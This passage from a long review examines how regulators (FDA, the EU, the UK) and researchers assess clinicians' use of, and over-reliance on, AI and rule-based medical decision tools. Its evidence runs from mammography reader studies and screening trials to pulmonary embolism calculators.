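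This approach works well when an error can be traced to a fault on the screen. It is less useful for assessing reliance on the AI. A doctor who accepts a poor dose recommendation may have trusted the display too much or may have planned to give that dose anyway. A standard validation test cannot distinguish these cases because it has no comparison group working without the advice.

### How much of the evidence FDA sees

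FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) sets out how much of this work a manufacturer has to submit. FDA issued the guidance on 29 May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August. In 2016 FDA proposed a list of device types whose human factors data it most wanted to see. In 2022 it replaced the list with a draft based on each product's risks. The final version keeps that approach and uses three categories.

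| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change does not affect how people use the device | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical task is new or affected, or there are good reasons not to submit a new validation test | Also the reasons, a description of the users, setting, training and interface, and known use problems |
| 3 | FDA needs to see a new validation test | Also the formative work, the use-related risk analysis and the full test results |

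The manufacturer finds its category by answering up to four questions, which FDA calls decision points.

- **A.** Is this a change to a device that FDA has already authorised? If so, go to B, and otherwise to C. A manufacturer can also answer yes for a new device if it is reusing human factors evidence from a similar product of its own.
- **B.** Does the change affect the interface, the intended users or uses, the setting, the training or the labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1. Otherwise, go to C.
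- **C.** Does a new device have any critical tasks, or does a change to an existing one add or affect any? If not, the submission is in Category 2. Otherwise, go to D.
- **D.** Considering the history of the interface, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls, should FDA see new validation results? If so, the submission is in Category 3, and otherwise in Category 2.

In response to comments on the 2022 draft, FDA added more risk factors to consider when choosing a category, and point D leaves manufacturers the most discretion. Two of FDA's examples show how it works. A new finger-prick lancet involves critical tasks, but it is simple and much like lancets sold for years, so the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a validation test. An implanted drug pump whose programming screen changes from monochrome to a colour touchscreen falls in Category 3, because the interface is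 complex and people are known to have made errors with it.

The sepsis display would very likely fall in Category 3 as well, because it is new, several of its tasks are critical, and neither the manufacturer nor FDA has any history of its use. The category is less clear for a display that gives only a risk score, and its manufacturer might argue that the screen is simple. At the July event, Maiorana declined to define a complex interface, saying that complexity depends on the users and the setting, and that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what the word means.

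The categories determine what a manufacturer sends to FDA but don't change what it should test. Fiala confirmed at the event that the same standard of validation testing applies to similar devices in Categories 1 and 3. FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep their human factors records even if they don't submit them.

### A better algorithm behind the same screen

In one of FDA's Category 1 examples, a manufacturer improves only the detection algorithm of a device that marks possible lesions in the digestive tract. This changes an authorised device (yes at point A) but does not affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling (no at point B). Fiala and Maiorana offer two paragraphs of sample wording for the submission. In it, the manufacturer states that users can operate the device without serious use errors, that the new algorithm does not affect the interface, labelling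 or training, and that it is therefore submitting no further human factors test data.

This is sensible for most use errors, because endoscopists who could see and interpret a box around a lesion last year can still do so. Repeating the test with another 15 endoscopists would delay a better product for little benefit.

However, the algorithm decides when the box appears, and endoscopists may respond differently if it starts to appear more often or in different places. Suppose the old version marks 80% of lesions. Endoscopists act on 95% of these correct marks, and they find 70% of the unmarked lesions themselves. Together they find

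0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, or 90% of lesions.

The new version marks 90% of lesions, but it also marks more harmless folds of tissue. If endoscopists tire of the false alarms and act on only 80% of the correct marks, they find

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.79, or 79%.

Patients are worse off even though the algorithm has become more sensitive. Over-reliance could also cancel the improvement, but only if it were severe. If endoscopists still acted on 95% of correct marks but searched less carefully, the new version would do worse than the old one only if they found fewer than 45% of unmarked lesions. These figures are invented and show only that users' behaviour can change even when the screen does not.

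FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists repeated model updates among the things that make an AI device harder to interpret and explain. It also recommends that the labelling state how well the device performs, for example its sensitivity and specificity. A better algorithm would normally change those numbers, and therefore the labelling, so the answer at point B would be yes.

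FDA treats a larger reservoir for the implanted pump this way. The new volume has to appear in the labelling, so the manufacturer moves on to point C and explains that no critical task is affected, and the submission falls into Category 2. If the maker of the lesion detector also had to address point C, it would at least have to consider whether the new pattern of marks affects how endoscopists search. In the example, the detector is in Category 1 only because its labelling is assumed to stay the same.

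In FDA's defence, the manufacturer has to submit evidence of how well the device performs as well as a human factors section. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main performance evidence is typically a reader study. The manufacturer may well discover that endoscopists have become less accurate if it repeats that study with the new algorithm, but not if it measures only the algorithm's own accuracy.

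The principle that categories do not affect testing offers less protection than it seems to, because FDA says in the draft that it generally does not assess compliance with its quality system rules when reviewing a 510(k) submission. A manufacturer might decide internally that a new algorithm needs no user testing, and the reviewer might see only the two paragraphs about that decision.

### Understanding an output and relying on it

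FDA's draft guidance on AI devices has an appendix on usability, written mainly for products that do not need a full validation report, for instance because they have no critical tasks. FDA's general guidance focuses on serious harm, but under the appendix manufacturers may also have to address lesser risks from misuse or misinterpretation. If a manufacturer relies on information to control a risk, such as a warning about patients for whom the model is unreliable, it should show that users can find and apply that information.

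FDA singles out AI partly because doctors may be unable to check a deep neural network, even with full details of its inputs and weights, whereas they can follow a simple decision tree and see why it led to a recommendation. Checking is harder for doctors who have little training in interpreting models, have to act urgently, or see no biological reason for the result. For more complex devices with several risk controls, FDA suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. It also warns that explanations can seriously mislead users if the manufacturer has not designed and tested them well.

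An invented device in the same draft helps show the difference between understanding and reliance. It screens electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for "Disease X". It detects 87% of patients who have the disease and correctly clears 83% of those who don't. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 174 of them and 136 of the other 800, so 56% of its positive results are correct.

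A test of understanding could ask doctors what a positive result means. The correct answer is that the patient needs further examination, not that the patient has Disease X. The instructions also warn that a negative result should not rule out further examination in a high-risk patient, and a second question could check whether doctors know this.

A doctor may answer the question about the warning correctly and, half an hour later in a busy clinic, send home a high-risk patient with a negative result. To test reliance on the tool, researchers would have to show doctors such a case and see what they do. Of the 1,000 patients above, 690 would have a negative result, and 26 of these (4%) would have the disease. But if half of a high-risk group had the disease and the tool were equally accurate for them, 14% of those with a negative result would have it.

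FDA comes close to asking for a test of this kind. It wants manufacturers to show that users can apply important information "in the actual context of clinical decision-making". Elsewhere in the draft, it recommends considering how the human and the AI perform as a team, and asks whether a clinician with the device does at least as well as one without it. But a good average for the team can hide over-reliance, as it may have in the Madrid study, unless the manufacturer reports results separately for right and wrong advice.

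The draft also includes a less helpful measure, people's willingness to use a device. FDA notes that suitable information about the device has been shown to more than double this willingness. That may reduce non-use, but it helps only if users can still recognise errors.

Hospitals may learn little about usability testing from the published summary of a submission. FDA's sample summary for the Disease X tool has only one sentence on human factors, which states that the manufacturer carried out testing and provided the recommended documentation. A hospital could not tell from this how many doctors took part, which errors they made, or whether the tool ever showed them a wrong result.

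FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. In its plans for fiscal 2026, FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels, along with the guidance on human factors submissions that came out in May. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, told a conference that the centre plans to issue the final version. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that guidance on AI is among the priorities for fiscal 2027. Until a final version appears, the recommendations on usability show FDA's thinking but are not in force.

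FDA has begun to consider devices that use generative AI, which can give different answers to similar questions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper in which FDA proposes grading risk on two scales. One is how much the device does by itself, from providing information to acting autonomously, and the other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on an incorrect output. FDA also acknowledges in the paper that some users may be unable to recognise incorrect outputs and may rely on them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

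The paper therefore treats reliance as a central part of the risk, but the evidence it proposes would not always measure reliance. Manufacturers would first test the device's knowledge and safety without patients, then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. The second stage could include tests on past patients' data, silent trials, encounters with actors playing patients, and prospective studies. A device could pass a silent trial without anyone learning how clinicians respond to its mistakes. The paper is not even draft guidance, and FDA may drop or change any of these ideas.

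### The international standard and the law in Europe and the UK

Manufacturers that sell in several countries usually organise their usability work around the international standard IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020. Its process resembles FDA's. The manufacturer describes the users and the setting, identifies situations in which a use error could cause harm, improves the design through formative evaluation, and then evaluates the finished interface. The manufacturer can select situations for the final evaluation based on how severe the possible harm is. The standard does not set a number of participants, so a test that satisfies it may still be too small for FDA.

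Like FDA's 2016 guidance, the standard does not treat a result caused by a device malfunction as a use error. A manufacturer could therefore argue that wrong advice is a fault in the algorithm, and try to make it rarer without testing whether doctors notice it. Since no model is always right, that testing is also necessary.

In the European Union, Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 requires manufacturers to limit use error by reducing, as far as possible, the risks that arise from a device's ergonomic features and the place of use. They must also take account of users' knowledge, experience and training. The regulation does not specify a usability test, and manufacturers commonly rely on IEC 62366-1 to show compliance. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check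 devices before sale.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about reliance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on its output, which the Article calls automation bias.

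Article 14 does not specify how a provider should demonstrate any of this, or how much over-reliance is too much. One manufacturer might add a line to the screen reminding doctors to use their own judgement, while another might plant errors in a simulation and count how many the doctors miss. The simulation would provide much better evidence. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, incorrect findings misled medical students even though they had been told to double-check the software.

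The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date, originally August 2027, applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. Its device regulations still build on older EU directives, which also require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, has non-binding guidance on human factors that recommends a process much like that of IEC 62366-1. In 2021 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI together, which FDA also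 cites in its draft. The document doesn't specify a test, and manufacturers have no legal duty to follow it.

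## Reader studies compared with the clinic in medical imaging

Researchers can check laboratory results against the clinic much more directly in medical imaging than for sepsis advice. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, doesn't change, so a radiologist who judged it in the clinic can judge it again in a laboratory years later. Biopsies and later screening usually show whether the woman had cancer.

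*Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) explains that reader studies can test AI aids and other new imaging systems against a reference, such as digital detectors against film. Most comparisons of reader studies with clinical practice come from breast screening. Several involve no AI, but they are still the best evidence on whether reader studies predict what happens in practice.

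### The same readers and the same scans

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with others none of them had seen. The radiologists did better on average in the clinic (P = .035) and differed less from one another there (P < .01). In *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, Gur (2009) adds that readers performed about equally well whichever rating scale they used, so an unfamiliar scale probably doesn't explain the gap.

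Missing information may explain some of the difference. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had software that marks suspicious areas in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Their study in Sydney kept the available information the same in both places. Ten expert readers each reread about 200 of their own past examinations, either at their usual workstation or in a laboratory. Some readers worked without the women's earlier mammograms, to test whether that mattered.

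Soh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement between test readings and the original clinical readings was 0.72 to 0.73 when earlier mammograms were available and 0.69 when they were not. Five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, and agreement between their first and second readings was 0.77. On this evidence, test readings match clinical readings almost as closely as they match repeat test readings.

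The W values make agreement look stronger than it is, because two unrelated sets of ratings would have a W of about 0.5. For two readings, the ordinary rank correlation is 2W − 1, which is 0.46 for the laboratory and only 0.54 for the experts' agreement with themselves.

In Sydney, the readers tended to find more cancers in the test than in the clinic, although the difference in sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was not statistically significant. The choice of scans probably explains part of the difference. The team designed each set to contain ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at 50%. If the reader then finds nine of the previously caught cancers and four of the missed ones, sensitivity rises to 65% without any change in skill or care. The five other experts found a median of 70% of the cancers in a set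 with this composition.

### Whether good test readers are good clinical readers

A test could give inaccurate estimates of every reader's accuracy and still rank the readers correctly. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared 83 US radiologists' results on test sets of about 110 mammograms with their results in practice. Average sensitivity was 87% in practice and 69% in the test. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologist does not recall for further examination, was 91% in practice and 74% in the test.

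Those gaps seem to come mainly from the scans and the marking standard. In the original clinical readings of the test scans, sensitivity was almost the same as in the test, and specificity was lower (47–62%, compared with 62–69% in the test). Different radiologists had made most of the clinical readings, so this comparison is looser than those by Gur and Soh.

Radiologists' test results correlated only weakly with their performance in practice (0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity), and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. For sensitivity, the correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69) on test sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, and close to zero on sets with 30. Earlier studies reviewed by Miglioretti and colleagues found moderate correlations, but for different measures. Rutter and Taplin found a moderate correlation for specificity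 (0.41) but not for sensitivity, whereas a later Sydney study found the reverse.

Some of this weakness comes from the clinical records. The radiologists whose sensitivity the team could estimate had read an average of 26 cancers in the three years before the first test. Over 26 cases, a radiologist who truly finds 87% of cancers could score 13 points higher or lower by chance, so even a perfect test would correlate only loosely with these records.

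### Why a difference can carry over when the scores do not

Developers and regulators mostly want to know whether a new system is better than the old one. In *The reproducibility of changes in diagnostic figures of merit*, Samuelson and Abbey (2017) examined whether laboratory and clinical studies give the same answer. They collected 20 studies of three changes in breast imaging: replacing film with digital mammography, adding ultrasound, and adding tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of X-ray.

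A radiologist who recalls more women finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Plotting the share of cancers found (sensitivity) against the share of healthy women recalled (the false-positive rate) for every recall threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy scan. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on where the radiologist sets the threshold. Samuelson and Abbey also used expected utility, which is sensitivity minus about 1.03 times the false-positive rate at a suitable point on the curve.

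For each measure, they divided the new method's result by the old one's and calculated the probability that all studies of the same change shared one true ratio. A very small probability means the studies differ by more than chance would explain.

| Ratio of new method to old | Digital instead of film | Ultrasound added | Tomosynthesis added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.17 | 0.003 | < 0.0001 |
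| False-positive rate | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| AUC | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Expected utility | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

The false-positive ratio in laboratory studies never reliably matched the ratio in clinical studies, and the sensitivity ratio did so at best for the change from film to digital. Samuelson and Abbey conclude that ratios of AUC and expected utility are reproducible across both kinds of study.

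Suppose, for example, that a new method helps radiologists distinguish cancers from healthy tissue equally well in the laboratory and the clinic. They keep their old threshold for recalling patients in the laboratory, but in the clinic, where managers watch the recall rate, their threshold is already higher, and they raise it further when the new images make them more confident.

| | Old method | New method |
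|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: sensitivity | 79% | 90% |
| Laboratory: false-positive rate | 12% | 12% |
| Clinic: sensitivity | 69% | 69% |
| Clinic: false-positive rate | 7% | 2% |
| AUC in both places | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Based on the laboratory study, we would expect readers to find more cancers, but the only change in the clinic would be fewer false alarms. Only the AUC shows that both effects come from the same improvement.

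Anything that affects both methods equally tends to cancel out of a comparison. For example, if the laboratory withholds earlier mammograms, radiologists do worse with both the old method and the new one. But laboratory conditions that help only one method bias the comparison. This can happen with an AI aid, because its value depends on how much attention radiologists give its marks, and that may differ between the laboratory and the clinic.

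Samuelson and Abbey's conclusion is also slightly stronger than their evidence. The probability of 0.04 for AUC in the film comparison would count as disagreement by the usual standard, although they did not correct for testing 12 ratios. Their laboratory studies had between 5 and 17 readers, too few to rule out modest differences. Because the calculation pools all the studies of a change, some of the disagreement about sensitivity may be between clinics.

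### Rare cancers and enriched test sets

In Samuelson and Abbey's collection of studies, cancers made up 7% to 50% of the cases in laboratory studies and roughly 0.5% to 1.5% in clinical ones. Researchers enrich their test sets with cancers because, at six cancers per 1,000 women, a set with 100 cancers would otherwise need almost 17,000 examinations.

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They may stop looking sooner because they expect to find nothing, or they may want stronger evidence before reporting a finding. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who added 100 cancer cases to ordinary clinical work slowly enough that only about 1% of scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same cases in a test set where half the scans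 showed cancer, they missed 12%. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not have caused the whole difference.

Few experiments change only the prevalence of abnormal cases. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) screened more than 11,000 abstracts for *Systematic review* and found just three. In one, six readers looked for blood clots in lung angiograms, and their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when prevalence went from 20% to 60%. Gur's group ran the other two, apparently with the same 14 readers of chest X-rays, and found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy between 2% and 28%. Many reader studies use a prevalence well above 28%.

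These results are compatible if low prevalence mainly raises readers' threshold for calling a case abnormal. Sensitivity and false alarms would then both fall, while the AUC would stay about the same. Gur's chest studies measured accuracy mainly by the AUC, so they could have missed this shift.

The prevalence effect should make laboratory sensitivity too high, yet the radiologists in Gur's mammography study did better in the clinic. Several influences probably affect readers at once. An enriched set makes them more alert, while missing information and the lack of consequences may make them less accurate. The balance will differ between studies, so nobody can correct a laboratory figure by subtracting a standard amount.

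### Older computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography reached the US market in 1998. The software looked for patterns such as clustered specks of calcium and marked them on the image. It relied on hand-designed features and much weaker machine learning than current products use.

The early evidence was encouraging. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected cancers that radiologists had missed but that were visible in retrospect, and found that the software marked 77% of those that warranted recall. In a study of 12,860 women, Freer and Ulissey (2001) had radiologists record a decision before they saw the marks and then revise it. With the marks, radiologists found 19.5% more cancers, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. However, a radiologist who must record a decision before seeing the marks has to search the whole image unaided, as endoscopists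 did with half of the Barrett's oesophagus videos. In routine work, she may search less carefully because she knows the marks are coming.

Larger studies of CAD in practice were disappointing. Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, without a clear gain in cancers found. Lehman and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found that the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD. In a British trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled more women. This more favourable result suggests that CAD could partly replace a second reader, even if it adds little to the first.

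A study reported by Patient Care, a magazine for clinicians, shows one way the benefit could have disappeared. Among visible cancerous masses that the software had marked, doctors found 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. Among those it had left unmarked, they found 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. At these rates, the software would have to mark about 95% of such cancers before the small gain made up for the loss. Doctors seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, a form of over-reliance that a study of marked lesions alone would not detect.

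Enriched test sets also hid how few marks are correct when cancer is rare, the same problem as with rare unsafe doses. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers and puts one false mark on every healthy scan. About one mark in four is then correct in a set with 30% cancers, but only about one in 200 is correct in screening with six cancers per 1,000 women.

CAD still had defenders. Health Imaging's *Radiologists should ally with CAD, but not solely rely on it* reports a lecture in which the radiologist Matthew Freedman argued that the software finds "things" and the doctor then has to classify them as harmless or not. His description is fair, but it means the radiologist does most of the difficult work.

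### Current AI in live screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the strongest evidence from live clinical use of current AI. Its software, Transpara, also has a published reader study. Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) had 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms, including 100 cancer cases, with and without an earlier version of the software. With the software, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 and sensitivity from 83% to 86%, with no loss of specificity.

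The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Under the rule described in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that it scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

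Finding more cancers could mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening round. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial showed that AI was not worse on this count, but did not show that it was better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

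The reader study therefore predicted the direction of the result correctly, with somewhat more cancers found and no increase in false alarms. The gains of three points in the laboratory and nearly seven in the trial cannot be compared directly, because the laboratory study compared each reader with herself and the trial compared two ways of organising a screening service. Some of the trial's gain may come from sending the riskiest scans to two readers who know that the scans are high-risk. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists.

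The German PRAIM study shows in more detail what radiologists did with the AI's advice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, and the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software labelled more than half of all scans "normal". It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only when a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

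After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, because the AI group included more low-risk scans. The result therefore depends more on adjustment than a randomised trial's would. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

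Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts, accepted 1,077 (48%) and overrode the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, in a population where roughly one woman in 160 had a cancer found. Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations in the AI group, whereas the older software marked most scans. This rarity probably helps explain why radiologists took the alerts seriously. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 16 seconds on those labelled normal.

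The "normal" label carries the opposite risk, since it indicates that cancer is even less likely than usual. Radiologists sent 5.2% of these scans for a joint decision in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group, so they do not appear to have cleared them without scrutiny. But they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 such scans with AI and 2.3 without it. The comparison is unadjusted and includes only 45 cancers, so chance or a difference between the groups could explain the gap. In more than half of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two readers used the AI, which gave some protection against over-reliance that a single-reader service would not have.

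Software that sorts scans creates one group in which cancer is fairly common and another in which it is extremely rare. Radiologists may read the two groups differently, and an enriched reader study could hardly have measured that difference.

### From images to treatment advice

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* separates perceptual tasks, such as spotting a lesion, from open-ended reasoning about a diagnosis or a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both perceptual tasks. Results from imaging should carry over best to advice on similar yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will deteriorate. Researchers can draw an ROC curve for these predictions and check them against what later happens to the patient.

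A recommended dose has no such curve, because researchers can't tell from the patient's recovery which dose was best. They also can't preserve the case as they can a mammogram. They could show intensive care doctors the records of patients those doctors treated a year earlier and compare the two sets of decisions, but the records would leave out how the patient looked and what the nurse said.

Missing clinical context can affect even the interpretation of images. In one experiment that Boone and colleagues review, only 23% of 129 observers gave the same diagnosis for two identical endoscopy cases when the researchers supplied misleading background information. In another, two specialists interpreted ultrasound images less accurately in a research setting than in the clinic, and the gap narrowed once they could see the patient's earlier information. Treatment decisions depend far more on such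 information, so the gap between testing and clinical practice is probably larger for them.

The prevalence effect probably also applies to doctors checking a dosing tool, for whom the rare target is a dangerous recommendation. In the Imperial College simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, a proportion as high as that of cancers in many mammography test sets. If doctors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as radiologists seem to do with cancers, they would let through a larger share of unsafe doses on the ward than in the simulation. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same unsafe doses, with three safe doses for every unsafe one in the first group and 50 in the second.

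## Tools tested before launch and followed into use

Researchers can check a test of clinical advice only by following the tool into routine care, because nobody can replay a treatment decision the way a radiologist can reread a mammogram. Few teams have published both the test and the follow-up. Most of the published pairs concern pulmonary embolism, and the tools apply fixed rules without machine learning. They are still useful evidence, because a doctor has to find, read and believe a rule-based score just as she would an AI's.

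### The Wisconsin embolism tool in simulation

A clot in the lung can kill, but its symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, usually have other causes. A CT scan of the lung's arteries can confirm or rule out a clot in most cases, but it exposes the patient to radiation, so guidelines recommend that doctors estimate the risk first. The Wells score adds up points for seven findings. A patient who scores above 6 goes straight to CT. A patient who scores from 2 to 6 has a D-dimer blood test, and a normal result effectively rules out a clot at that level of risk. Below 2, the doctor applies a second checklist, the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC). If all eight items are negative, the doctor can stop testing, and if any is positive, she orders a D-dimer.

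*Application of human factors to improve usability of clinical decision support* (Carayon, Hoonakker and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that runs these steps inside a Wisconsin teaching hospital's Epic record system. The tool fills in some items from the patient's record, calculates both scores and recommends a D-dimer, a CT scan or no test. The team had analysed the department's work, held design sessions and focus groups with clinicians, and carried out a heuristic evaluation.

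Between April and June 2018, 24 residents (doctors in specialist training) and eight senior emergency physicians tried the tool in a test copy of Epic. Each first worked through five written patient cases with MDCalc, a popular website of medical calculators, and about a week later through five nearly identical cases with the new tool.

| | Web calculator | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions | 84% | 94% |
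| Average time per patient | 117 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Screens and windows used | 16 | 10 |
| Clicks | 16 | 18 |
| Confidence in the decision (0 to 100) | about 80 | about 80 |

Physicians also reported a lower workload with the new tool, and 28 of the 32 preferred it. Their decisions may have improved because they took the steps in the recommended order 98% of the time with the new tool and 51% of the time with the website, which let them skip the Wells score. Practice may also have helped, since everyone used the website first and then saw much the same patients again with the new tool. Carayon and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they could have settled the question by having half the physicians start with the new tool.

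Physicians departed from the tool's recommendation in eight of 160 decisions. In seven of the eight, they ordered no test when the tool advised a D-dimer. From these results, one would expect doctors on duty to follow nearly all of the tool's advice and to test too little when they disagreed with it.

However, the researchers had told the physicians they were evaluating a new tool and instructed them to complete it for every patient. They also compared one calculator with another. A doctor who adds up the score in her head uses neither, so the tool adds 96 seconds to her work instead of saving 21.

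### After the launch in Wisconsin

One emergency department began using the tool in December 2018. The team later surveyed its physicians, and 47 of them (56%) replied. Like the physicians in the simulation, they rated the tool's usability as high, but they seldom used it. AHRQ PSNet's *Usability of a human factors-based clinical decision support in the emergency department*, a US government summary of the survey, draws the same contrast. The simulation had correctly predicted how physicians would rate the tool, but those ratings were a poor guide to whether they would use it.

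A lack of workflow integration stood out as the barrier. Workflow integration is, roughly, how well a tool fits the timing, order and division of the work around it. For *Workflow Integration Analysis of a Human Factors-based Clinical Decision Support*, Salwei, Carayon and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 of the department's physicians and found 134 remarks about what helped or hindered this fit. They grouped the remarks into 25 components under four dimensions. The questions below are invented examples of what each dimension might cover.

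| Dimension | Example of a question about the embolism tool |
|---|---|
| Time | Does the doctor have a spare minute at the point when she needs the score? |
| Flow | Does the tool come up before she has decided on a scan, or after? |
| Scope of the patient's journey | Does it help only with the choice of test, or also with what follows the result? |
| Level | Does it suit one doctor working alone, or the whole team? |

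The team had looked for such problems before launch. *Assessing workflow of emergency physicians in the use of clinical decision support* describes how the team analyzed emergency physicians' work to find barriers early enough to influence the design. The 32 physicians in the simulation also gave short interviews at the end. Salwei, Carayon and colleagues found that most of the barriers the physicians raised were about how the tool fit into their workflow. One was that the tool did not support teamwork between residents and attendings, the senior doctors who supervise them.

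In a US teaching hospital, a resident usually sees the patient first and then agrees on a plan with the attending, so the doctor who fills in the score may not be the one who decides on the scan. The simulation could not show this because each physician worked alone, but the physicians knew it from their own shifts. Their comments predicted use better than their times, decisions or ratings did.

But such comments are hard to act on. *Post-implementation usability evaluation of a human factors-based clinical decision support* (Salwei, Hoonakker and colleagues, 2023), another analysis of interviews with 12 physicians after the launch, reports 294 barriers and facilitators. Designers can't tell from that count which few barriers will stop people from using the tool. The remark about teamwork may also have seemed less important in 2018 than it does in hindsight.

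### The New York embolism tool

Press, McCullagh and colleagues (2015), in *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool*, tested a Wells calculator for an emergency department in Queens, New York, and predicted that more physicians would use it as a result of the testing.

The hardest design question was when the calculator should appear. The team tried opening it with the patient's chart if the triage nurse had recorded symptoms that suggested embolism, and opening it later, when the doctor ordered a test for embolism. Four residents thought aloud while working through written cases. They said the early version was more likely to influence them because they already had a plan by the time they ordered a scan, but early in the visit they did not yet have all the information the score requires. The team made the calculator fill in more fields automatically and adjusted the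 early trigger, then ran near-live sessions in which three more residents treated actors. The residents still did not settle on the best time for the calculator to appear.

The two kinds of session also differed in how willing residents seemed to follow the tool. In the think-aloud sessions, residents said it was better than clinical judgement for patients at intermediate risk. In the near-live sessions, two residents saw an actor playing such a patient, and both rejected the tool's assessment and its suggested orders. Press and colleagues report that residents tended to rate these patients as high-risk and order a CT scan when the tool advised a D-dimer. Two residents are a very small sample, but they disagreed with the tool in favour of more testing, whereas the Wisconsin physicians, who had only written notes, favoured less. Perhaps physicians worry more about missing a clot when the patient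 is in front of them.

For *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, Richardson (2021) interviewed 12 emergency clinicians at two large New York hospitals between June and September 2019. All of them used a Wells tool whose current version had been running since January 2016. This tool is very probably a later version of the one tested in Queens, because it belongs to the same health system (renamed Northwell), applies the same score and opens from the same kinds of order.

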